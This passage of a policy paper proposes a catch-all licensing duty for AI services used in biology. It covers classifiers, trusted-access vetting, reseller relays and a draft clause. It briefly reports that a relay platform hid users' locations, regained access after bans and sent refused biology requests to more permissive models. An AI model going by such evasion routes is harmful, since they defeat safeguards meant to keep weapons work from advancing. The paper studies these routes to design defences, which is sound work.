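| EAR section 744.24, November 2026 | Knowledge that a data centre provides computing above the limit to companies from certain countries, or notice from BIS | Advanced chips in foreign data centres | Probably none, unless the model runs in a data centre that exceeds the limit |

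Section 744.24 is particularly unsuited to biological models because its limit is based on computing power. The limit is a total processing performance of 12 million, calculated by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit operations, that is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10¹⁷) operations per second.

The earlier American reporting threshold for biological models was 10²³ operations. At a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, training a model of that size would take about 37 hours. Chips run below their peak speed in real training, but at 40 per cent of the peak it would still take only about four days. A customer could therefore stay within the limit and train a model larger, measured by training operations, than almost all the biological models that Halstead knew about. Running a finished model takes much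 less computing than training it.

A lower limit would not solve this problem. It would cover many more harmless customers, and a small model could still be dangerous if its developer had trained it on the right data. The older catch-all controls would still apply to a small training job, but only if someone knew about the weapons use or the government had sent a warning.

The rule also treats all customers from the restricted countries the same, whatever they use the chips for. A data centre would need a licence to rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese vaccine company, while a weapons laboratory in a country outside the D:5 group could rent any number without triggering section 744.24. This may be a sensible compromise for AI chips, since the government wants to limit China's computing power in general, but the same approach in biology would lose the main advantage of a catch-all.

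The letter to Anthropic is more relevant, because it restricted access to a hosted model directly. It responded to cyber risks, and a jailbreak that helps someone attack a computer network may not help them work with a biological virus. But a letter about a biological model could cause the same practical problem. If it banned all foreign nationals and the provider did not know its users' citizenship, the provider might have to shut out everyone, including vaccine researchers in Boston. A letter that named one suspicious institute would avoid most of this harm, if the provider could recognise that institute among its customers.

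## What can a provider know about a customer's purpose?

A company that hosts an AI model can often see more of a customer's work than a company that sells laboratory equipment, because it may have weeks of questions, draft documents and results. But the same biology can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, so seeing the work does not always reveal its purpose. A customer can also lie, buy through a reseller or use a service that keeps no records. And when almost all customers are innocent, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate detector will be innocent.

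### What an equipment seller sees and what an AI company sees

The fermenter manufacturer in the earlier example could check the buyer's address because it had to deliver the machine. After delivery, the manufacturer would probably learn little more unless the buyer needed a repair.

A chatbot provider usually starts with less information about a customer's purpose, since customers don't have to explain why they want an account. But it learns more as the customer works. She may describe her experiment, paste in a grant application, and return a week later to ask why her results look wrong.

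The provider of a hosted biological design tool may learn much less about a customer's purpose, since a user can submit a protein sequence without explanation. A design firm probably knows the most because its staff talk to the client, and it may hear afterwards whether the design worked.

| Signal | Equipment seller | General AI model | Hosted design tool | Design firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company name and delivery address | Often an email address and payment card | Anything from nothing to a verified name | Named client with a contract |
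| Affiliation | Usually on the order | Unknown unless the customer mentions it or applies for special access | Known if the host requires registration | Usually known |
| Stated purpose | Known if the seller asks | Often comes up in conversation | Often missing | Discussed with staff |
| Content | Type and quantity of equipment | Questions, documents and answers | Sequences or structures with little context | Specification and finished design |
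| Pattern over time | Repeat orders | Possibly months of conversations | Number and type of queries | Successive projects |
| After delivery | Repairs and spare parts | Follow-up questions | Further queries | Feedback on the design |

An AI provider may see evidence of a customer's purpose that a supplier of goods would not. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on accounts it had shut down, describes a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to draft emails to suppliers. The emails presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation, but the same user had Claude write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. A supplier would have seen only the emails, while Anthropic could also see the briefings. The company still considers such cases hard to catch,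 because each request for a quote or a supplier's name looks mundane by itself.

### Identity checks and trusted access at AI developers

Someone who asks a chatbot about biology does not normally have to prove a legitimate purpose. Developers instead limit what the model will do for the public and offer more to customers they have vetted.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for biological requests and answers the company considers risky. When a classifier flags one, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then narrowed the classifiers in August 2026, which cut these switches by about 85 per cent in its testing. People asking about symptoms or studying for an exam should now notice far fewer switches, but virology, toxicology and molecular design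 still go to Opus 5. The 85 per cent figure does not measure how much misuse the classifiers catch.

Professional biologists can seek fuller access through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. It offers Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards meant for professional research, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and at launch only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

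OpenAI's checks resemble the questions an export licensing officer might ask. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The customer may use the service only for the activities in its approved application, and must tell OpenAI if the information changes. The customer must also put a named person in charge of watching for insider threats, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI therefore relies on the customer for some of the monitoring, which makes sense when the danger is a rogue employee but would not help if the institution itself wanted a weapon.

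OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-sciences model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that access would go to organisations that do legitimate research and have strong security and governance controls. By June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Applicants for OpenAI's life-sciences access complete a government ID check and give basic business information.

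Monitoring continues after vetting. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the company still blocks help with weaponization and watches for abuse. This is sensible because verifying a customer's identity does not establish what she will do later. These documents all describe rules, not results, so they don't show how often vetting keeps out a dangerous customer.

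### Access rules for design tools

Hosts of biological design tools have fewer established procedures. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes sorting tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level, but a user would need a specific project to download one at the highest. The host might check the project by asking for grant documents or contacting one of the user's colleagues.

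Carter and Butchello would let hosts apply a less demanding check when users reach the tool through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets them run a model without holding a copy. The host can then watch how people use it. Even a simple count of queries might reveal unusual use, and a host could flag a user of a general protein tool who suddenly asks for designs related to a dangerous pathogen. They acknowledge that many of these methods are underdeveloped.

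Some providers' access rules already depend on who the user is. According to Carter and Butchello, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an API, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale hosts its ESM3 model and openly provides a smaller version for academic research. Such rules serve commercial aims as well as security. Checking for a non-commercial affiliation keeps out drug companies but does little to screen for weapons work, and a state laboratory could pass the check.

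Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, agrees that an API lets a host monitor what users submit and receive, but argues that managed access would cost too much for the academic groups that build many of these tools. He also doubts that managed access suits current tools, partly because security experts have not defined which threats developers should guard against. In an academic group, a doctoral student might set up a server, check new users for two years and then graduate, leaving nobody to read the applications. Carter and Butchello also worry about staff turnover, and think that shared platforms could check users more consistently.

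### What DNA synthesis firms do

DNA synthesis firms, which make physical DNA from sequences customers send them, are the closest working comparison. Like an AI company, a synthesis firm receives a digital request from someone it may never meet. It also has to consider the customer's purpose, because a pathogen gene can be used in a diagnostic test or in something dangerous.

Firms that follow good practice compare each order with known pathogen and toxin sequences. Carter and Butchello explain that if nothing matches, firms check that the customer belongs to a plausible institution. If the order resembles a pathogen or toxin, firms look more closely at the customer's identity, scientific background and project. They often also request documents proving the institution's legitimacy and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. These checks go further than the ones Carter and Butchello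 propose for even the riskiest AI tools.

The firm has two advantages over a chatbot provider. A sequence match gives it a fairly clear reason to ask questions, whereas a conversation about fever in mice may not become worrying at any obvious point. The firm can also hold an order for several days while the biosafety officer replies, but a chatbot customer expects an answer in seconds. AI may weaken the first advantage. Rivera warns that new tools can design sequences unlike any known sequence of concern.

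The DNA synthesis industry shows that companies can routinely ask customers about their purpose. It is hard to tell how accurately they judge the answers, because there seems to be little public data on how many orders firms flag, clear after a phone call or refuse. Rivera recommends structured stress tests of both sequence and customer screening, which would provide some of the missing evidence.

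Customer checks also tend to favour famous institutions. Carter and Butchello report that interviewees worried about the effect on newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South. A new laboratory in Ghana might have no website, few publications and a founder who uses a personal email address. An established state institute has the right paperwork, even if one of its departments works on weapons. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to make the decision. That would be fairer to the laboratory in Ghana, but slower and more expensive.

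### Why a provider can see the work and misread the aim

Biologists often have good reasons to work with dangerous pathogens and toxins. Producing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A provider could read every message about such a project and still not know whether the customer intended harm.

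A scientist might be honestly mistaken about the purpose of her work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If one of them had used a chatbot, she could have honestly described her work that way and passed an identity check under her own name.

Anthropic's misuse report describes five biological cases that show how hard it is to judge a customer's purpose. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The text suggested that civilian scientists would do the research at a military institute. The content and affiliation together led Anthropic to investigate further, and it found a platform that had concealed its users' locations. Anthropic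 acknowledges that such research could help vaccine developers, but it could also make the virus more dangerous.

Another customer used Opus 5 to draft a full grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But learning which genes help a virus evade immunity could also help someone make a virus stronger. In a case involving toxins, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports for a national programme. That looks suspicious, though scientists also keep details vague to protect unpublished work.

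Anthropic wrote of the researchers, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. It still banned the accounts. In the toxin case and another about venoms, it said it did so because the users were in regions where it does not offer its service. That judgement is much easier than the one a catch-all duty would require, because a company can establish a customer's location without deciding what the research is for.

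The findings "met some skepticism", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps up AI drug programme*. Outsiders can't check the cases without knowing the institutions or the biological agents. Anthropic also runs the kind of trusted-access programme that its report recommends. Still, Anthropic leaves open the question of the researchers' intent, which makes the report more credible as evidence of how hard intent is to judge.

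The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If most of the work is harmless even in a group the company singled out for concern, the harmless share among all customers must be far higher.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 20 want to make a weapon. Its detector flags 90 per cent of those 20 and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Such a detector would be impressive, and nobody knows whether a real one could do as well.

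The detector flags 18 dangerous customers and about 1,000 of the 999,980 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of its flags are correct. Trained reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they keep 90 per cent of the true flags and clear 95 per cent of the false ones, about 16 dangerous customers and 50 innocent ones remain flagged.

The company could next ask those 66 customers to explain their work. Suppose it can verify the explanations of 45 of the innocent customers, but also those of four dangerous ones with good cover stories. That leaves 17 unresolved cases, of which 12 are dangerous customers.

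| Stage | Customers with weapons aims | Innocent customers | Share with weapons aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 20 | 999,980 | 0.002% |
| Flagged by the detector | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| Kept after review | About 16 | About 50 | 24% |
| Unresolved after questions | 12 | 5 | 71% |

A detector's flag alone is not knowledge in the American sense, which requires at least awareness of a high probability of prohibited use. It may not even be a red flag, because BIS's examples of red flags are concrete facts, such as a customer refusing routine training, whereas a detector might react to the word "virulence" in a student's essay. But the flag is a good reason for someone to look at the conversation.

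A red flag most plausibly appears during the review, when a person reads the messages and finds something that does not fit the customer's story. The company should then ask questions before continuing the service. A one-in-four chance is still hard to call a high probability, but it might well be enough under Australian law or in the EU countries where grounds for suspicion trigger the duty.

The company would have the strongest case for claiming knowledge after a customer has failed to explain the problem. Even then, the figures are averages and may not fit an individual customer. Someone may fail to reply because she is on holiday, whereas a customer who writes that he wants to poison a city gives the company knowledge at once. By this stage the company has also missed eight of the 20 dangerous customers, and five innocent scientists may have to wait for a licence.

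Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the result. If only two customers had weapons aims, about 3 per cent of the cases left after review would be real. The example also assumes that the detector makes one decision about each customer. If it instead had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each request, and each customer made 100 requests, it would flag about 95,000 innocent customers at least once, assuming independent errors.

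A company can make its flags more accurate by concentrating on riskier work. Suppose all 20 dangerous customers are among 20,000 who use advanced virology features. The same detector would produce 18 true flags and about 20 false ones. But the innocent customers in this group are virologists, whose work looks much more like weapons work than an accountant's does, so the detector may wrongly flag more of them. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent, there would be about 200 false flags, and only 8 per cent of all flags would be right.

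If the government warned the company about a named institute, the company would not have to judge the institute's aims, but it would still have to identify the institute among its customers.

### Resellers, agents and unlogged use

A reseller can make that search very difficult. The account behind the orthopoxvirus grant belonged to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. To Anthropic, one customer's virology and another's homework could appear to come from the same user. Shutting down the account would stop both, but perhaps only briefly. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case regained access within days of a ban.

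Many intermediaries are legitimate. A software company might build an AI model into an electronic laboratory notebook and sell it to universities. The developer would know the software company, which would know the universities, and only the universities would know their scientists. BIS faced a similar problem with foreign data centres, and its rule requires chip suppliers to ask about their customers' customers. An AI developer could ask its resellers to do the same, though a reseller that exists to hide its users would presumably lie.

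Automated agents can also split the evidence of a customer's purpose between companies. Suppose a scientist explains her project to an AI agent, which then sends 500 protein sequences to a design tool on another company's server. The agent's provider has the explanation, while the tool's host sees only sequences and an account name. Neither may have enough information to notice a problem. A large number of queries is also weaker evidence of purpose when an agent can send hundreds quickly. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that basic user checks would help keep AI models and other bots out of hosted tools, but many scientists will have good reasons to use agents.

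When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on designing proteins, it gave the model open-source design tools. A customer could do much the same on her own computers, and then the agent's provider would be the only company that could see any of the work.

Zero data retention, under which a provider does not keep a customer's messages, creates a different gap in what the provider can know. Hospitals and drug companies have good reasons to want it, such as protecting patients' records or an unpatented molecule. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators cannot review a month of conversations and see that harmless-looking questions formed a worrying project. An earlier safeguards plan from Anthropic paired real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones, which require stored messages.

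For its cybersecurity programme, Anthropic generally requires enrolled users to accept data retention so that it can monitor misuse, although organisations with an exemption can still use zero retention. It plans to have large customers store the data on cloud systems they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect and respond to misuse. This could work well when a drug company wants to find a rogue employee, but it is less reassuring if the drug company's managers know about the misuse, because they would be reviewing their own conduct.

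### The incentive not to look

A duty based on knowledge can penalise the company that tries hardest to find out what its customers are doing. In the invented example, a provider with a detector has to pay people to review about 1,000 flags and upsets some good customers. A competitor with no detector avoids both. If one of its customers later turns out to have made a weapon, it can truthfully say that it saw no warning signs.

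American law removes only part of the advantage a provider gains from not knowing a customer's purpose. A manager who switched off the alerts for one profitable laboratory would be deliberately avoiding the facts, which is no defence. But a seller generally has no duty to investigate without a red flag. A company that stores no messages for anyone, because its customers value privacy, has probably not deliberately avoided the facts about any particular customer.

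It is harder to classify a company that kept logs, found several worrying projects in them and then stopped logging. The company might have stopped because customers demanded privacy, or it might have used those demands as an excuse. Investigators would want to see what managers wrote to each other before the change.

Competition makes the problem worse. The platform in the chikungunya case sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic therefore lost business because of its checks, without necessarily stopping the research. If customers can switch this easily, a provider has less reason to spend money investigating their purposes, unless its competitors are legally expected to make similar checks.

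Some companies look for misuse anyway. Anthropic searched for biological misuse and published what it found, and OpenAI continues to monitor customers it has already approved. They may want to prevent a disaster, protect their reputations or persuade governments that they can be trusted with powerful models. These motives are probably weaker for a little-known reseller. A university group hosting a design tool may have no wish to avoid knowing how it is used, but lack the money to pay anyone to read the logs.

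## What would a catch-all duty for biological AI services say?

A catch-all duty for biological AI services would have to make companies act on warning signs without rewarding those that avoid noticing them. Paragraph 7 of the Australia Group guidelines already provides the core of such a duty. Under it, a company needs a licence if the government has warned it about a weapons use, and must notify officials if it is aware of one itself. Section 744.24 of the EAR adds a way to deal with intermediaries that will not name their customers. But both texts cover items that go abroad, so a government would have to write several parts of the rule from scratch.

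### A draft clause

The whole duty could fit into seven paragraphs:

1. This duty binds anyone who runs an AI model for other people's biological work, resells access to such a model, or uses one to design molecules or sequences for customers. It applies to every customer, at home or abroad.
2. If the authority informs a provider that a customer may be working towards biological weapons, the provider must suspend the work that the notice describes until the authority grants a licence.
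3. If a provider is aware that a customer is working towards biological weapons, it must suspend the service and notify the authority within one working day. Awareness includes awareness of a high probability. A provider that deliberately avoids the facts counts as aware.
4. If a provider has reasonable grounds to suspect such work, it must withhold the suspicious part of the service and make reasonable enquiries. If these do not settle the doubt within ten working days, it must notify the authority, even if the customer has cancelled or left.
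5. If a reseller refuses or is unable to identify the customer behind suspicious work, the doubt remains unsettled. The reseller may identify the customer to the authority instead of the provider.
6. The authority must answer a notification within five working days, by releasing the service or requiring a licence, and must decide a licence application within 30 days. If it does not answer a notification under paragraph 4 in time, the provider may resume the service. Providers and customers may appeal to an independent body.
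7. A provider must keep a record of each doubt, its enquiries and its decision for five years, along with any messages it holds that raised the doubt. It need not store other conversations for this purpose.

The time limits are illustrative, and a government could reasonably choose others. The table shows what the draft takes from the two existing texts.

| Element | Australia Group guidelines | EAR section 744.24 | New in the draft |
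|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Unlisted items, including software and technology | Advanced chips and servers for foreign data centres | Services, even if no item moves |
| Who must act | Exporter | Supplier, and whoever holds the hardware | Hosts, resellers and design firms |
| Government warning | Licence | Licence | Suspension of a service already under way |
| Company's own knowledge | Notify, and officials decide | Licence | Suspension as well as notification |
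| Suspicion | No duty | Resolve red flags before going ahead | Enquiries, then notification |
| Silent intermediary | Officials consider whether a broker can name the end user | Presumed knowledge | The reseller can answer to officials instead |
| Deadline | None | Existing data centres have 90 days to obtain a licence | Deadlines for officials, and an appeal |
| Records | None | The data centre's customer checks | Doubts and how the provider handled them |
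| Customers at home | Not covered | Data centres at home not covered | Covered |

### Which services and companies should it cover?

The draft covers any hosted model when someone uses it for biology. Limiting the duty to the most worrying design tools would spare ordinary chatbots, but officials would first have to list the tools, and a catch-all is supposed to work without a list. A narrower duty would also miss a weapons scientist who uses a general model to find out why an experiment failed. Under the broad version, companies would have little to do unless something triggered the duty, so a company whose chatbot helps students revise for biology exams would rarely have to act.

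Breadth also makes the rule harder to avoid by building a tool into another product. Under the Australia Group guidelines, governments should not let exporters defeat the controls on goods by putting a listed component inside an unlisted machine, if the component is the machine's principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it. Similarly, a software company that built a protein-design tool into an electronic laboratory notebook would count as a reseller under the draft.

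The draft binds every company in the chain and expects different things of each. The company with the customer's contract is best placed to ask questions, while the company that runs the model can cut off access. Developers are few, and the largest can afford lawyers and investigators, but a developer may see a single account where a reseller has a dozen clients. Binding only resellers would also leave a gap, because some resellers exist to hide their clients.

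Section 744.24 is a useful precedent for extending the duty beyond the original seller. According to WilmerHale, it applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including a data-centre operator that had no part in importing it. The draft likewise covers a university group that hosts someone else's model. Such a group may have no compliance staff, but it can still block an account when the government sends it a name.

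### Should suspicion be enough?

The least burdensome version of the duty would apply only when the government warns a provider about a customer. Britain's record with controls on goods suggests this can work, and providers would not have to judge customers' intentions. But the duty would not cover a customer unknown to the intelligence agencies, even one who told a chatbot what he was planning.

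Adding an awareness trigger closes that gap. The Australia Group guidelines do not define awareness, so the draft uses the broad American definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. But a provider will seldom be able to tell that misuse is highly probable just by reading a customer's messages.

A suspicion trigger catches more of these cases but also affects more innocent people. Under the strictest version, such as Austria's rule for goods, a company needs a licence as soon as it has grounds for suspicion. The draft follows Britain's approach and gives the customer a chance to explain first. In the earlier hypothetical example of a company with a million customers, that step would send 17 unresolved cases to the government rather than 66.

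An automated flag would not normally amount to reasonable grounds until a person had looked at it. A company might then be tempted to leave its flags unread, but that would probably count as deliberately avoiding the facts. The draft does not require a company to build a detector, so it only partly removes the incentive not to look. A general duty to monitor would remove more of that incentive, but companies would have to read far more private research.

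Asking questions also warns a dangerous customer that the provider is suspicious. A government could therefore let providers go straight to officials when they think questions would lead the customer to destroy evidence or switch to another service.

### How quickly should officials answer?

A pump manufacturer can hold an order for a month and lose little, but a laboratory that loses a design tool mid-experiment may have to discard samples or miss a grant deadline. Under the draft, only the suspicious part of the service is suspended while the provider makes enquiries, which limits the damage. But if officials then had no deadline for their decision, the delay could end a project that they had never found to be dangerous.

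Experience with genetic data suggests this is a realistic worry. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide who may use individual patients' genetic data. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and it is difficult or impossible to appeal. The paper's own proposal for pathogen data includes guaranteed response times and an appeal to a neutral arbiter. The draft copies both ideas.

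To give the officials' deadline force, the draft lets a provider that only suspects weapons work resume the service if officials do not answer in time. If the provider is aware of weapons work, the suspension continues until officials decide. In cases of suspicion, a small licensing office that received too many reports might accidentally let a dangerous customer regain access. Keeping the service suspended would be safer in that case, but it would also leave an innocent laboratory without the service because the government had too few staff.

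### What should providers keep?

Section 744.24 is a more useful guide to record-keeping than the Australia Group guidelines, which do not require records. Just as a chip supplier keeps records of a data centre's customer checks, an AI provider could record its concerns, the questions it asked and why it was satisfied.

The draft requires a provider to preserve only the messages it still holds when a doubt arises. A stricter rule would require providers to store every biological conversation. Investigators could then review months of work, but hospitals and drug companies could no longer choose a service that keeps no messages, and anyone who broke into the archive could steal a great deal of unpublished science.

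Providers can do some monitoring without reading the content. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how people use sensitive data, such as a sudden surge in downloads or access from an unexpected country. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good picture of normal use in this field, so false alarms are likely. A provider could do the same monitoring for a customer who has opted out of data storage.

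### Why include customers at home?

The Australia Group coordinates export controls, so its guidelines cover transfers to places outside a government's jurisdiction. But someone who wants a biological weapon may live in the same country as the provider. A duty with the same limit would require an American company to act on its suspicions about a customer in Lyon but not about one in Ohio.

Including everyone also avoids citizenship checks. Anthropic had to shut out Americans in June 2026 because it could not separate them from foreign users in time. Under the draft, a provider would have to know which account had raised the concern, but not its owner's citizenship.

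Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the main American biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants, which leaves much of the private sector with voluntary commitments. They argue that rules on dangerous data should bind all scientists. The same reasoning supports a duty that applies wherever a customer lives.

The draft would probably need a new statute in the United States, because export law is a poor basis for licensing what one American sells to another. It would also be more intrusive, since the government could decide whether a citizen may keep using a source of information. A legislature that found this excessive could require companies to report domestic customers but leave further restrictions to a court.

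### Why license the customer instead of each query?

A traditional export licence covers a specific transaction, such as a shipment of two fermenters to a named buyer, which an official can examine before anything leaves the factory. But a customer of an AI model often cannot describe her next query until she has read the last answer. Each query may also be harmless by itself, so an official who reviewed queries one at a time could approve every step of a worrying project.

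The number of licence applications would also be unmanageable. A laboratory that sends 150 queries each working day makes about 3,000 a month. If each query needed a licence, five such laboratories would submit more applications in a month than British exporters submitted for standard individual licences in all of 2025.

It makes more sense to license the relationship between the provider and the customer. A licence could name the customer and the project, list the parts of the service the customer may use, set an expiry date, and require the customer to report any change of plan. Officials would review the project once, and the provider would then check that the customer's work stayed within that project.

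American export law already has rules of roughly this form. Under the validated end-user programme, BIS approves a foreign company, and American exporters can then ship certain items to it under one general authorisation instead of many individual licences (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS extended the programme to data centres in 2024. The November 2026 rule removed that extension but kept the general programme, according to National Law Review (2026).

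Section 744.24 comes even closer to licensing a service, because some data centres now need a licence to keep serving existing customers. The January 2026 chip rule is a model for licence conditions, since it made licences depend on how the recipient checks its own customers.

These precedents support the form of the licence more than its use in suspicious cases. BIS gives validated end-user status to companies it trusts, whereas the draft would license customers who had already raised concerns. A licence could also give false comfort if a vaccine laboratory turned to weapons work after its approval. BIS treats a new use of chips already abroad as a new transfer, and a licence for an AI service would need a similar rule for new projects.

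Suspending a whole account can cut off people who have done nothing alarming. A university account might serve 400 people, of whom one has asked something alarming. The provider should suspend the smallest unit it can separate, such as one user or the virology functions, and leave the rest of the account running. A suspended customer may also go to a competitor, and only the government can warn all the providers in its jurisdiction at once.

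A licence for a single transaction still suits some design firms. If a customer orders one enzyme and the firm delivers one file, the order is much like a shipment, and officials can review the specification before the firm sends the file.

### A university laboratory with a plausible project

A laboratory at a Colombian university uses a hosted design tool to predict how changes in a dengue virus protein would affect antibodies. The laboratory says it is developing a vaccine. The provider's detector flags the work, and a reviewer looks at the account.

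The professor has published on dengue for years, her university is easy to find, and the queries fit the project. The reviewer sees nothing suspicious, makes a short record and closes the case. The laboratory never learns about the review, and no official spends time on it.

Two months later the same account starts submitting proteins from an unrelated virus. This doesn't fit the project, so the provider withholds that part of the work and asks about it. The professor replies that a new doctoral student has joined her group, and sends the student's grant letter. The provider confirms the grant with the funder and restores the service within three days. If every foreign user of the tool needed a licence, she would have had to get one before she began.

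The draft helps the professor, but it would equally help a state laboratory with a fake vaccine project and real publications. The provider would probably close that case too, unless the government warned it about the laboratory.

### A reseller that will not name its client

A trading company asks a Danish design firm for a modified version of a protein toxin. It says its client is developing a cancer treatment, which is plausible because drug developers use toxins to kill tumour cells. The firm asks who the client is, and the trading company refuses to say, citing a confidentiality agreement.

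The firm might reasonably accept that explanation for a detergent enzyme, but this order is for a toxin, so the secrecy is enough to justify suspicion. The firm does not start the design. It asks for evidence of the project and a certificate naming the end user, similar to the one licensing officers consider when a broker is involved in an export of listed goods.

Under the Australia Group's text, the firm would have no duty at this point, because it is not aware of any weapons use. If Section 744.24 covered such orders, it would be much harsher, because the firm would be presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolved the doubt.

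That presumption works fairly well for the location of a company's headquarters, but presuming that an unnamed drug company is making a weapon would go too far. The draft therefore treats the reseller's silence as an unresolved doubt and lets the trading company give the name to officials in confidence.

After ten working days without an answer, the firm notifies the authority. Officials contact the trading company, which identifies its client as a small drug developer in Belgium. The officials check the developer's research and release the order two days later. The design firm still does not know the client's name, but it can go ahead.

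The trading company might withdraw the order as soon as the design firm asks a question, and try a competitor. The draft requires the firm to report an unresolved suspicion even if the order is withdrawn, so officials would at least know that somebody had tried to order a toxin in secret. In the earlier fermenter example, by contrast, the American manufacturer could have cancelled the sale without telling BIS about the buyer.

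### An account the government has warned about

The authority tells a provider that a named research institute may be working on biological weapons. The notice includes the institute's email domain, two billing addresses and the names of three scientists. The provider doesn't have to know why officials are worried, and officials may be unable to explain without exposing a source.

The provider finds one account under the institute's email domain and suspends that account's biological work within an hour. It also asks its resellers to search their records. One reseller finds a matching billing address and suspends that client, while another finds no match because the scientists opened an account under false names.

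The institute's public health department uses the same account to track influenza outbreaks. The provider applies for a licence on the institute's behalf. After reviewing the department's work, officials let it keep working with the outbreak data but not use the design tools. Banning the whole institute would have been simpler, but it would have interrupted useful disease surveillance.

The draft works best in this case, as long as the notice is specific. If officials had named only a country, the provider would have had to either shut out all its customers there or guess which ones the officials meant. A notice does not bind providers in countries that have not adopted the duty, so the institute could open an account with one of them the same day.

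### Would managed access do better?

Managed access starts much earlier than a catch-all, because the host checks a user before anything suspicious happens. In the framework by Carter and Butchello, the checks depend on the tool's risk and on whether the user wants to query or download it. Their example of a medium-risk tool is a model that designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy so that they can evade existing immunity.

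A user would have to be identifiable and belong to a legitimate institution or group to query that model on the host's server. Someone who wanted to download it would also have to give a reason. The host might check that person's government identification or arrange a video call, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work.

Managed access is a better way to find out who the users are. Every user of a medium-risk or high-risk tool goes through the checks, so a host gains less by avoiding questions. In the Colombian laboratory case, the host would have had the professor's identity and affiliation before the first flag appeared. In the trading company case, managed access might have stopped a reseller from getting an account without naming the people who would use it.

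But the framework is voluntary, and it relies on the good-faith judgement of hosts, who have no access to intelligence about a respectable-looking institute. Carter and Butchello say that a host could respond to a flag by following up with the user or refusing to produce an answer, and a few of the people they consulted suggested a link to law enforcement in some cases. A catch-all would provide that link, with rules about when a host must use it and how quickly officials must respond.

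Managed access and the catch-all would therefore work well together, with managed access providing identities and ordinary checks, and the catch-all dealing with warnings and unresolved doubts. Government involvement could, however, make scientists less willing to register. Carter and Butchello report concerns that foreign users might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some scientists might fear losing funding if they revealed their research interests. Requiring hosts to report every flag would make those fears worse, which is another reason to let users explain first.

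### Would it be better to restrict dangerous data?

Another approach is to keep the most hazardous data away from developers, so that fewer models acquire dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data that could teach a model how changes in a potential pandemic virus make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity.

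For the two highest levels, approved researchers would work inside a secure computing environment. They would run their programs there and could take out only results that had passed a check. If they trained a model on high-hazard data, the environment should prevent them from taking out the raw weights.

Some evidence suggests that leaving viral data out of training could limit what a model can do. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training data. Evo 2's developers trained their model of genetic sequences without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans.

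Some of the people behind the proposal also tested whether someone could undo the effect of leaving data out of a model's original training. When they trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it improved at predicting such sequences and at identifying variants of the Covid virus that escape immunity. This supports their view that the data matter, but it also shows that leaving data out offers limited protection if the same data are easy to get elsewhere.

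Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore control newly created data, including the laboratory results that link a mutation to its effects. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach continues to improve, restricting laboratory results would achieve less. The proposal also depends on other leading countries adopting similar rules, since a dataset published in one country is soon available everywhere.

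Data controls would be better than a catch-all at preventing new design tools from becoming dangerous, particularly tools whose developers intend to publish the weights. They would do less about a general chatbot that helps someone plan ordinary laboratory work, because the necessary knowledge may be in textbooks and published papers. The operator of a secure environment would also need a rule for handling an approved researcher who started behaving suspiciously, which the catch-all could provide.

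### What about a list of dangerous capabilities?

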